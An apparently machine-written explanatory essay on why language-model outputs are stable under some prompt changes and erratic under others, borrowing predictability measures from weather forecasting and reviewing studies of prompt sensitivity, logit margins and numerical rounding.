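# Why AI behaviour is predictable in some input regimes and erratic in others

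## What predictable and erratic behaviour mean, and what a regime is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one short piece at a time. People use such models to answer questions, sort records, write software and operate other programs. Some of a model's answers stay the same under every rewording anyone tries, while others change when two options are listed in a different order. The requests that lead to these two kinds of answer can look much alike. Being able to tell them apart in advance would help a great deal, because a safety test covers only the inputs it includes.

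*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned, phrasing the question six ways. Six of the models favoured walking every time. The seventh favoured driving every time, which is the right answer because the car has to be there. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. The model classified about 3,500 rows of data from ten datasets. In one task, for example, it classified a blood donor as "no" or "yes" from a row of figures. By contrast with the car wash results, 23% of its classifications changed when the order of the options was reversed.

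### From a context to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far (the context), it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The context passes through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every position in the text as a list of numbers called a hidden state. An operation called attention adds information from all the earlier positions to the hidden state at the last position. The model then multiplies the last position's hidden state from the final layer by a matrix of learned numbers to get one raw score, or logit, for each token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through this arithmetic with a toy customer-service agent in *The Token Not Taken*.

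In the toy example the final hidden state is (1.0, 0.5) and the row of the matrix for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a number that the operator can usually set. Higher values flatten the probabilities and make the choice more random.

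| Next action | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A decoding method then uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling at T = 1, the toy agent would escalate the case about one time in five. The model adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation, so one different token changes the input to every later step.

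A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which in practice means greedy decoding and should remove the chance involved in drawing a token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that this happened about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b. The usual cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how these last-digit differences can change which token ranks first when two scores are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and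 significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Three senses of "predictable"

Three properties of model behaviour are easy to confuse. Repeatability means that the same input, under the same conditions, gives the same output. Local stability means that similar inputs give similar outputs, which requires a definition of "similar". Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity when the inputs differ in wording or formatting but not in meaning. Forecastability means that evidence from some inputs supports correct inferences about how the model will behave on others.

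*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions through tools. Its "consistency" is close to repeatability, and its "robustness" is close to local stability. Its "predictability" is narrower than forecastability and concerns whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures.

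*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), a gene-selection study, offers tentative evidence that models can be repeatable without much local stability. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of measurements from lung tumours and lymph nodes. For each gene, the table recorded how much its activity differed between the two tissues (the effect size) and how strong the statistical evidence for that difference was. Each model picked the 20 most promising genes out of 127 borderline ones, ten times per prompt at temperature zero, and its lists barely varied between runs of the same prompt. One version of the prompt asked for a choice based on both effect size and evidence, while another put effect size first and used the evidence to break ties. When the prompt changed from the first version to the second, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Gemini 3 kept 3, and Claude Opus 4.5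 kept all 20.

The two prompts give different instructions, and Riasat concedes that the new lists may partly reflect the new criterion. A model that followed both prompts faithfully might well return two different lists. So the results of 3 out of 20 for Gemini and 20 out of 20 for Claude don't prove that either model is behaving well or badly. They do show that ten matching runs of one prompt are no guide to what a slightly different prompt will produce.

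GPT-6 Luna Decisions is a cleaner case, because reversing a list of options doesn't change the question. The model gave the same decision whenever Zhang and colleagues repeated an identical request, but reversing the options changed 23% of its classifications, 22% of its decisions about whether a sample was anomalous and 12% of its verdicts on claims about a table. Between 92% and 100% of the changed decisions moved to the option now listed first, so the behaviour is unstable but fairly easy to forecast.

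Stability also has little to do with being right. The six models that favoured walking to the car wash almost never changed their answers when the question was reworded. Another of Riasat's tasks asked models to list every gene that passed a strict significance threshold. None did, so the correct answer was an empty list. Claude Opus 4.5 had zero agreement with that answer, which means that it listed genes that did not qualify, while the other two models got it right. The work on tables by Zhang and colleagues shows the same pattern at a larger scale. For the four models built to return probabilities, 17% to 23% of the decisions in row classification and anomaly detection were wrong and stayed the same through every rewrite of the table, so checking for flips cannot catch these errors.

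Behaviour can also be random on each attempt but steady in the long run. At T = 1, nobody can predict what the toy agent will do with the next customer, but over a thousand identical requests it will look up the order about 637 times. Rabanser and colleagues use a score that separates this randomness from failing the same tasks every time. For each task they estimate the probability p of success over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over tasks. Two agents can each succeed 90% of the time and still score differently. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks scores 1, while one that has a 0.1 chance of failing each task scores (0.8)² = 0.64 in the long run. The difference matters to an operator because repeating a task and taking the majority answer helps the second agent but not the first. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with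 five runs per task and the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, scores were only modest, even for the newest models.

Averages hide much of this variation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote across the paraphrases. Yet the majority verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the original verdict for 23% of the questions, and the score stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out.

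Some of the instability may come from bad paraphrases. For the school arithmetic questions, human annotators disagreed with the automatic check for equal meaning on nearly 8% of pairs. With a stricter check, GPT-4.1's majority verdict differed from the original on 2.0% of these questions, down from 3.1%, while GPT-3.5's rate stayed near 13%. So the effect is real for the weaker models, but the measured rate for the stronger ones depends noticeably on paraphrase quality.

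Robustness reported as an average can hide changes in individual answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes prompts such as one about whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Over 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the subject, here the dog, first. That supports a forecast of the rate, but some individual answers could still have flipped in each direction. The robustness score that Rabanser and colleagues use for paraphrases can also miss such flips, because it divides average accuracy on the reworded tasks by average accuracy on the originals.

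### What makes a regime more than a label

A regime is a set of inputs and operating conditions within which a model's output responds to changes in the same characteristic way. The output might hardly change, change in proportion, or change abruptly. Operating conditions include the temperature, the server's batching and any standing instructions.

An observer must be able to recognise a regime before seeing the outcome, and an input's membership in the regime must predict how the model will respond to changes that nobody has yet tried on that input. Without these two conditions, the definition would allow somebody to collect every question on which a model changed its answer and call the collection its erratic regime. That label would fit the data perfectly but would not help predict the model's behaviour on the next question.

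The car wash question comes close to passing this test. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and found that each model's preference for walking faded smoothly as the distance grew. The six failing models switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The distance is known before the question is asked, and well below a model's switching point the answer will be "walk" however one phrases the question. Near that point, the wording probably matters again. The pattern also carried over to new errands. Across the car wash, a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away, the same six models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. However, the switching point differs between models, so it has to be measured for each one.

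Confidence is a broader candidate. Zhang and colleagues measured it as the probability that a model gave its chosen option on the original request, which is available before any rewriting. They then rewrote the table in several ways that preserved its content, such as turning it into sentences or shuffling the columns. For the four models that return probabilities, between 32% and 40% of all row classifications changed under at least one rewrite, compared with between 1% and 3% of the most confident quarter. Confidence predicted which classifications would change about equally well for each type of rewrite taken alone, so the result doesn't depend on one format. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a rewrite shifts the scores slightly, which matters only when the top two options have nearly equal scores.

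In the same experiments, however, reversing the order of the options changed 14% of the classifications to which GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 0.8. These high-confidence classifications were stable when the table changed, but much less stable when the order of the options changed. A claim that behaviour is stable in a regime is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the model, the conditions and the kind of change.

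### Distribution shift

Developers train and test a model on a collection of inputs, and its users supply others. Any difference between the two sets of inputs is a distribution shift. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. For example, the makers of a homework helper might test it on questions typed by adults, and then children start using it. The spelling in the questions changes, but the answer to seven times eight is still 56.

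Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the features of each outcome stay the same. In flu season, more clinic patients have flu, but the illness causes the same symptoms as in summer. A cough is therefore more likely to mean flu, and a model calibrated to summer flu rates will miss cases.

The right answer can also change while the input stays the same, which is called concept shift. For example, someone might ask how much they can earn before paying tax, using the same words as last year, after the government has changed the threshold.

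Real deployments mix all of these, and each weakens a safety guarantee in a different way. Rabanser and colleagues list the mundane causes for agents: someone migrates a database, changes a response format or updates a tool library. They therefore recommend repeating tests over time.

A shift in the inputs does not always change the regime. Rewording the car-wash question in a dozen new ways shifts the inputs without changing the six models' answers. If users began asking about car washes 5 kilometres away, that would also be a covariate shift, and the six models, though unchanged, would go from nearly always wrong to right.

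The terms in-distribution and out-of-distribution describe inputs that are like or unlike a particular set of data, so they mean little unless the writer names that set. For example, a question can be ordinary compared with the training text but unlike anything in the safety test.

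## How weather forecasters measure predictability that varies with the situation

Weather forecasters have worked on a version of this problem for decades. The same computer model forecasts some weeks well and others badly, and forecasters want to know in advance which to expect. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather tend to grow until they ruin the forecast. These errors grow faster in some situations than in others, and in some they shrink for a while.

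### Why a chaotic system is not equally unpredictable everywhere

A one-line formula shows the effect. Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) produces a chaotic sequence. Suppose someone measures the starting point with an error of 0.001.

| Starting points | After one step | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.501 | 1.000000 and 0.999996 | 0.000004 |
| 0.100 and 0.101 | 0.360000 and 0.363196 | 0.003196 |

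The gap in the first row shrank by a factor of 250, while the gap in the second row more than tripled. The graph of 4x(1 − x) is an upside-down parabola, flat at the top (x = 0.5) and steep at the ends. Its slope is 4 − 8x, and one step multiplies a small error by roughly the size of that slope. Small errors therefore shrink when x is between 0.375 and 0.625, which happens in about 16% of the steps in a long run. Elsewhere they grow, by a factor of up to four. Over a long run, small errors double per step on average (using the geometric mean).

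A stable spell can be very brief. One step later, 1 and 0.999996 become 0 and 0.000016, so the gap has quadrupled. It keeps roughly quadrupling because the slope near zero is almost 4. By the fifth step the gap is larger than the original 0.001, and by the tenth one sequence is at 0 and the other at about 0.73. A forecast from 0.5 is excellent one step ahead but useless ten steps ahead, so any measure of predictability has to specify the number of steps ahead.

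### Lyapunov exponents, global and local

The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which two nearby states of a system separate (if positive) or converge (if negative). For the formula above, it is the long-run average of log₂|4 − 8x|, which equals 1, or one doubling per step. A system with several variables has a Jacobian in place of the slope, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each variable on every other. Multiplying the Jacobians along a path of k steps gives a matrix that stretches small errors by different amounts in different directions. If σₖ is the largest stretching factor, the largest exponent is

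Λ = lim (1/k) log₂ σₖ as k → ∞

This number has two weaknesses as a guide to a particular forecast. It is an average over an infinitely long run, so it contains no information about today's starting point. It also describes only infinitesimal errors. Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths (2000) point out in *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* that an error that stays infinitesimal can't limit a forecast, and that once an error becomes finite, the exponent no longer measures its growth.

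People often treat the reciprocal of the exponent as a typical time until forecasts fail. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999), in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems*, explain why this is misleading when errors grow at uneven rates. If errors double every half day in one kind of weather and every ten days in another, equally common kind, the average rate is 1.05 doublings a day. That rate suggests a doubling time of just under a day, but the average doubling time is 5.25 days.

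The local, or finite-time, exponent deals with the first weakness. It uses the same calculation but starts at a chosen state and stops after k steps. If it is negative, every sufficiently small error around that state will be smaller k steps later. For the formula 4x(1 − x) started at x = 0.51, the local exponent is −3.6 over one step, −0.8 over two and +0.1 over three.

Ziehmann and colleagues proved that regions with negative local exponents exist in two standard chaotic systems, the Ikeda map and the Hénon map, which move a point around a plane. In the Ikeda map, every small error shrinks after one step if the point lies within 0.135 of the origin. About 1.5% of the points the system visits in the long run have this property. The Hénon map has no such region for one step, but it has one for two steps. At one point in that region, any small error shrinks to three-tenths of its size in two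 steps.

They also tested errors of realistic size, using computer experiments rather than proofs. For the Hénon map, they placed 1,000 false starting points on a small circle around each true one. They counted the true point as highly predictable only if all 1,000 were closer to its path after four steps than at the start. With a circle of radius 0.001, the pattern of predictable places looked much like the one for infinitesimal errors. For the Ikeda map, they used a looser test that required more than half of the errors to shrink, and the patterns still agreed for errors as large as a fair fraction of the whole system's width.

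But some chaotic systems have no stable patches. Smith and colleagues proved that patches exist in the Lorenz system, three equations that simplify the motion of a heated fluid, but that the Rössler and Moore-Spiegel systems have none. Where patches exist, they fade as the forecast gets longer. O'Kane and Quinn (2026), in *On transversality and the characterization of finite time hyperbolic subspaces*, calculated local exponents for the Lorenz system over windows of different lengths. They found stable areas for windows of 5, 25 and 50 steps, but from 100 steps onwards the system was unstable essentially everywhere.

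The local exponent still assumes infinitesimal errors, and it requires equations for the system. Unlike the global exponent, it also depends on how one measures distance between states. A forecaster who cares mainly about temperature and one who cares about wind could get different maps of the stable areas.

### Errors of different sizes

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent drops the assumption that errors are infinitesimal. One picks an error size δ, measures how long an error of that size takes to grow by a factor r, and averages this time T over many starting points:

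λ(δ) = ln r / average of T(δ)

Mitchell and Gottwald (2012), in *On finite-size Lyapunov exponents in multiscale systems*, used r = 1.1 to study how switches between regimes affect error growth. Their model has a slow variable, driven by a fast Lorenz system, that stays near −1 or +1 for long periods and occasionally crosses over. The Lorenz system's path is shaped like a butterfly. It circles in one wing for a while, then switches abruptly to the other. Each circuit moves the slow variable by about 0.03, up or down depending on the wing.

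If two copies of the model are in different wings of the Lorenz system, their slow variables step in opposite directions, so errors of about 0.028 in the slow variable grew at a rate of 394 per unit of time, against 97.4 for infinitesimal errors. At a size of about 1.1 the rate fell to 0.004, so the growth rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with the size of the error. Two copies that far apart are probably still near the same resting place, and Mitchell and Gottwald link the slow growth to how rarely the slow variable crosses from one resting place to the other. When they replaced the Lorenz system with a Rössler system, which has no wings to switch between, the sharp peak in the growth rate disappeared.

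This is a toy model, and the peak depends on how the fast part drives the slow part. In another system the paper discusses, fast switching produced no peak. The finite-size exponent is also, again, an average over starting points, so it identifies which sizes of error are dangerous but not which situations are.

### Ensembles

Forecasting centres measure predictability more directly by running their model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. The runs form an ensemble, and the variance among them is its spread. If the runs stay close together, forecasters have more reason to trust the average forecast. The method works for errors of any size and needs no Jacobian, but it assumes that the real atmosphere behaves like one more member of the ensemble. If so, the squared error of the average forecast should match the spread when both are averaged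 over many forecasts, after a small correction for the number of runs.

In *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026) tested whether ensemble spread, the amount by which the runs in a forecast differ, indicates forecast error. They used 50-run ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to study winter forecasts of air pressure patterns near the ground, 14 to 46 days ahead. At each place in the northern hemisphere, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by spread, calculated the average squared error in each group and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means that differences in spread match differences in error, and a slope of 0 means that spread doesn't help distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones.

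At a point in northern Europe the slope was 0.62. In parts of eastern Canada it was indistinguishable from zero, and the average over the hemisphere was 0.39. Flaws in the weather model can't explain much of the average shortfall, because the slope was almost the same when Rupp and colleagues substituted one of the runs for the real weather. A better explanation is that 50 runs give a noisy estimate of the true uncertainty, so some easy situations end up in the high-spread group and some hard ones in the low-spread group. In eastern Canada, the true uncertainty also hardly changes from one forecast to the next, so the differences in spread are mostly noise.

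With only ten runs, the slope was close to zero almost everywhere. Averaging the spread over days 14 to 46 helped a great deal, and could make ten runs more informative than the daily spread of a larger ensemble. Part of the European result comes from regular seasonal changes in spread and error. When Rupp and colleagues removed these, the slope there fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

Spread can also indicate one aspect of an error but not another. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) evaluated short-range rain forecasts over Belgium from a conventional system and from LDCast, a generative AI model trained on data from another region. Both ensembles were slightly too narrow. Their spread gave a useful estimate of how large the error would be but very little indication of where it would occur.

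### Weather regimes

Forecasters also sort the weather into a few large-scale patterns, called weather regimes, that recur and last for days, and they measure skill for each one. Weather regimes are defined by what the atmosphere looks like, so forecasters still have to find out whether each one is also a regime in the wider sense, with its own characteristic response to small errors.

Büeler, Ferranti and colleagues (2021), in *Year-round sub-seasonal forecast skill for Atlantic–European weather regimes*, used a clustering algorithm to group pressure maps into seven patterns, plus a "no regime" category for days that fitted none of them. They examined 4,080 forecasts for 1997 to 2017. Their skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than using how often each pattern usually occurs. On average, the score fell to 0.1 after about 14 days. For European Blocking, in which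 an area of high pressure sits over central Europe and disrupts the usual westerly flow, it fell to that level after about 11 days. For Greenland Blocking and the Zonal Regime, it did so after 15 to 20 days.

Skill also depended on the season, lasting about five days longer in winter than in summer. The Zonal Regime was among the easiest patterns to forecast in winter and very hard in summer, when it is rare and short-lived. European Blocking was hard to forecast partly because its timing was hard to predict. Forecasts of it stayed skilful for up to five days longer when they only had to place the pattern within a seven-day window.

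These figures measure how well forecasters can predict whether a pattern will be present on a later day. A forecaster knows only today's pattern, and when Büeler and colleagues sorted forecasts by their starting pattern, they found few robust differences in skill. The groups were small, so the comparison may have missed real differences. Still, the evidence that the starting pattern identifies good forecasts is much weaker than the skill figures suggest.

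*Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) identifies the best and worst six-day forecasts from 1979 to 2023, then examines the weather patterns that accompanied them. The exceptionally good forecasts were associated with blocking over Scandinavia, while the exceptionally poor ones were more common in stormy, low-pressure patterns and in long periods with no weather regime. About 60% of the forecasts in each group included a change of pattern, which came earlier in the good forecasts than in the poor ones.

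Blocking is linked to good forecasts, yet European Blocking can be forecast skilfully only a short time ahead. This apparent conflict may arise because the two results concern different kinds of blocking and different measures of success. The stage of the pattern may also matter, since O'Kane and Quinn note that predictability is typically low while a block is forming. A label such as "blocking" is probably too coarse without the location, the season and how long the pattern has lasted.

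Other slow changes in the climate create similar opportunities. In *On the state-dependent predictability horizon in dynamical and AI forecasts*, Berner, Jaye and colleagues (2026) found that temperature forecasts several weeks ahead were better in some regions during El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. They are also investigating whether AI weather models capture this variation.

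### Time-lagged recurrence

Sorting days into seven patterns throws away much of what makes each day different. Time-lagged recurrence avoids this by giving every state its own group of similar past states. Dong, Faranda and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the predictability of dynamical systems*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a state, such as the pressure map for one day, and find the days in the record with the most similar maps, leaving out days close to it in time.
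2. Move each of those days forward by the forecast period, say three days.
3. Find the same number of days most similar to the map that actually followed the chosen day three days later.
4. Calculate the share of the days from step 2 that also appear in step 3.

If 60 of 100 similar days are still similar three days later, the index is 0.6. A value near 1 means that similar situations developed in similar ways. The method needs only a long record and a measure of distance, not equations or an assumption that errors grow exponentially. It ignores how far the other 40 days diverged, but Dong and colleagues offer an extended version that accounts for this.

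In the Lorenz system, the index for short forecasts was lowest where the butterfly-shaped path switches from one wing to the other. In winter weather over the Atlantic and Europe from 1979 to 2022, it was highest for the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern that closely resembles Greenland Blocking. For forecasts one day ahead, the index for Scandinavian Blocking and the Atlantic Ridge did not differ significantly from its value when there was no regime.

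Hochman, Alpert and colleagues (2019), in *A new dynamical systems perspective on atmospheric predictability*, had earlier rated weather types by how long a pattern persists and by its local dimension, a rough count of the ways the weather can vary around it. Long persistence and low dimension suggest an easy forecast. Dong and colleagues found that this relationship held for the European weather data but failed in the Lorenz system. There, states on the wings change quickly but are easy to forecast over short periods because neighbouring paths move together.

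The basic index uses the weather map that followed the day being measured, so nobody can calculate it for today. Dong and colleagues estimate it by averaging the index over past days that resemble today. This worked in the Lorenz system, but it relies on the record containing good matches.

### Applying these methods to an AI model

A weather model only approximates the atmosphere, and Ziehmann and colleagues suggest that flaws in models may spoil more predictions of real systems than chaos does. Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, has an advantage over a meteorologist because they can run the actual system they want to predict. The advantage shrinks when the model works as an agent, because they have no exact copy of the websites, programs and people it interacts with.

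A language model's hidden states are lists of numbers, so researchers can change them slightly and calculate Jacobians. Researchers have measured Lyapunov exponents in language models, and as with the weather, the values depend on the length of the window and the measure of distance.

An ensemble for a language model could consist of repeated samples from one prompt or of answers to many rewordings of it. Repeated samples reveal the randomness in token choice, and rewordings reveal sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Riasat's gene-selection test showed that neither method can replace the other.

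The ensemble also has to be large enough. If 10% of rewordings would change an answer, five random rewordings will all leave it unchanged 59% of the time, while fifty will do so only 0.5% of the time. Rupp and colleagues' result with ten runs suggests that small sets of rewordings will be poor at ranking individual prompts by stability. Pooling similar prompts might help, as averaging over several weeks did for the weather.

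A narrow spread is weaker evidence of accuracy for a language model than for a weather model. The real weather can plausibly be one more member of a good ensemble, but a language model's answers to a question may not include the correct one. Each of the six models that failed the car wash question gave the same wrong answer every time. Researchers therefore need to test, for each kind of task, whether the spread of a model's answers predicts its errors.

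Regimes and time-lagged recurrence would require a large log of past cases and a measure of similarity between them. For a customer-service agent, one could take a new request, find the 100 most similar conversations at the same stage and check how many were still similar ten actions later. Choosing the measure is the hard part, because requests that differ only by the word "not" can call for opposite actions, and paraphrases can share almost no words. The log also has to contain the changes that matter. If a company always lists the options in the same order, no one can learn from its records that reversing them would change the decision, as it often did for GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

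Better measurement won't remove every difference between a language model and the atmosphere. Text is discrete, so the smallest possible edit to a prompt changes one token. A Jacobian describes the effects of tiny changes to a hidden state, but there may be no prompt that produces the changed state. Finite-size measures suit text better, but they need a way to measure the size of an edit, and counting changed words is a poor one.

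A language model may also have no settled long-run behaviour. Global Lyapunov exponents are averages over an infinitely long run, and time-lagged recurrence assumes that a system keeps returning close to its earlier states. But a conversation ends, its context grows with every token, and developers replace the model every few months. Researchers can instead average over many separate conversations, but the result applies only to that mix of conversations and may not hold if the mix changes.

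Finally, people choose a model's inputs, and some of them want it to fail. A forecaster can tolerate a situation that causes trouble once in 10,000 days because nobody steers the atmosphere towards it, but an attacker who finds the equivalent prompt can send it every time. High average skill over a regime doesn't prevent this. A proof like the one for the Ikeda map, which covers every small error within a region, would still hold against an attacker, but only if the attacker made small changes and stayed inside the region.

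## When a small change to the input changes the answer

For a single token, simple arithmetic shows how large a change the model's choice can withstand.

### The margin between the top two tokens

Suppose that only two tokens have a serious chance of coming next. The margin m is the leader's logit minus the runner-up's. With two candidates, the softmax formula simplifies to

p = σ(m/T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

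where p is the leader's probability and T is the temperature. The slope of this curve, p(1 − p)/T, is the rate at which p responds to a small change in the margin. It is greatest at a tie, where p = 0.5, and falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The table shows the effect of adding 0.5 to the margin.

| Change in margin | p at T = 0.5 | p at T = 1 | p at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
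| From 5 to 5.5 | 0.99995 to 0.99998 | 0.993 to 0.996 | 0.924 to 0.940 |

A lower temperature makes p more sensitive near a tie and less sensitive far from one. Greedy decoding is the extreme case. The logits can change a lot without affecting the output, which switches only when a different token has the highest logit.

*FragileFlow* (2026) gives a short proof of how far an edit can move the logits without changing which option ranks first. If an edit moves every logit by at most ε, the highest logit drops by at most ε and each of the others rises by at most ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε. The top option therefore stays the same if ε is less than half the margin. The toy customer-service agent had logits of 2.5 for looking up the order and 1.35 for escalating the case, a margin of 1.15. Under greedy decoding, an edit that moves every logit by less than 0.575 cannot change its action.

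Although this holds even against an attacker, it addresses only half of the problem. Anyone who can see the logits can calculate the margin, but it is much harder to predict how far a particular edit will move the logits.

### Evidence from near-ties

If margins matter, small edits should rarely change a model's most confident answers, as Zhang and colleagues found when they rewrote tables. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven kinds of French multiple-choice task, after leaving out apostrophes, removing accents or adding typing errors. The heavier edits altered about 5 to 10% of the words and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In one case, Qwen3-14B correctly worked out 30,000/10/10 after a few words lost their accents, but chose a wrong option when one more word lost its accent.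 The probability of the right answer had already changed before this switch.

Models that grade other models' answers, known as LLM judges, provide a more direct test. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined the judge in Arena-Hard, a test in which a model compares pairs of answers. Here the margin is how strongly the judge prefers one answer, not a gap between logits. Rerunning the judge with nothing changed gave a different outcome for 43% of prompts with a margin of zero, compared with about 5% at the two highest margins. Across seven alternative sets of instructions, a third of the prompts always kept their original outcome and 6% never did. The average margin was 1.30 for the prompts that always kept their outcome and 0.65 for those that never did.

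The reruns also show why a study of rewording needs a control, because near a tie many verdicts change even when the wording doesn't. Without one, a researcher will attribute random changes to the wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each prompt 20 times and found that a second version of the judge's instructions increased inconsistency mainly on questions that were already borderline. That comparison covered only ten questions, and the second version also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

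In experiments for *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), even differences between graphics processors sometimes changed a model's answer when the options had almost equal logits. The researchers therefore excluded every case in which the top option led by less than 0.10 in probability.

### Rounding errors and the Jacobian

How far the logits move depends on how much the layers amplify or shrink a change in the input. Before the first layer, the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can add a tiny vector to the embeddings and measure the change in the final hidden state. If the vector has length ε and direction v, the change is about εJv, where J is the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to the embeddings. As in the weather calculations, changes in some directions are amplified much more than others.

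Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, compared this prediction with the results on real computers, where rounding interferes. They used Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-OSS-20B with ten from each. They measured

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

where x is the embedding, f(x) is the final hidden state and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With perfect arithmetic, D would settle at a fixed value as ε shrank. Instead, Islam and colleagues found three regimes:

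| Regime | Size of the perturbation | Effect on the final hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Below about 10⁻¹⁰ in one test | None, because rounding removes the perturbation |
| Chaotic | Slightly larger | Sudden jumps, of similar size in every direction |
| Signal-dominated | Much larger, such as 0.1 | Larger changes in the directions that the Jacobian stretches most |

These sizes are for 32-bit numbers. The boundaries moved to larger perturbations with 16-bit numbers and to smaller ones with 64-bit numbers, but the overall pattern remained.

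Islam and colleagues also moved the embedding in a long series of tiny steps and divided each change in the hidden state by the step size. The median ratio was zero because most steps left the hidden state unchanged. The mean ranged from 260,000 to 8.8 million, depending on the model and dataset.

Such numbers exaggerate the instability because they come from dividing rare, small jumps by even smaller steps. A jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹¹ has a slope of ten million. Over a series of steps, the hidden state never moved more than 0.015 from where it started, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset it moved less than 0.0004. In those three, the average margin and the smallest margin were identical to four decimal places. In the fourth, the average was 0.535 and the smallest was 0.504. Jumps this small will rarely change a token unless the top two are almost tied.

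Small changes to the input matter a great deal when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits, then tested a fine grid of points within 10⁻⁸ of that position. In about 16% of neighbouring pairs, the two points had different top tokens. The grid broke up into roughly 800 separate patches, with no clean border between the two answers. The researchers had to construct this tie because the leading token would normally be well ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary prompts come this close.

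Another of their tests suggests that the underlying function is much smoother than it appears from single measurements. One estimate of D was above 900, although the Jacobian's largest stretching factor was 615. When they averaged 100 measurements with slightly different random noise, the estimate fell to about 600, so the excess was apparently rounding error.

Islam and colleagues attribute failure rates of 23% to 31% in multi-agent systems to numerical instability. They didn't run any agents, so this is speculation. Rounding could still contribute, because a long output has many chances to include a near-tie between possible next tokens.

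### From wording to hidden states

Users can't move an embedding by 10⁻¹⁰, and even a one-token edit moves it much further. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain how such edits affect the output.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two versions of a prompt produce at some layer. Let π(y | h) be the probability of token y if the remaining layers start from h. A straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) gives

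log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇log π lists how much the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

|change in log π| ≲ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The output can therefore change a lot only if the later layers are sensitive, the two hidden states are far apart, or both.

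Liu and Chu measured the two factors in 11 models of at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for each question. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 to about 70. Their product increased through the network, as it did in the other models. By contrast, an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

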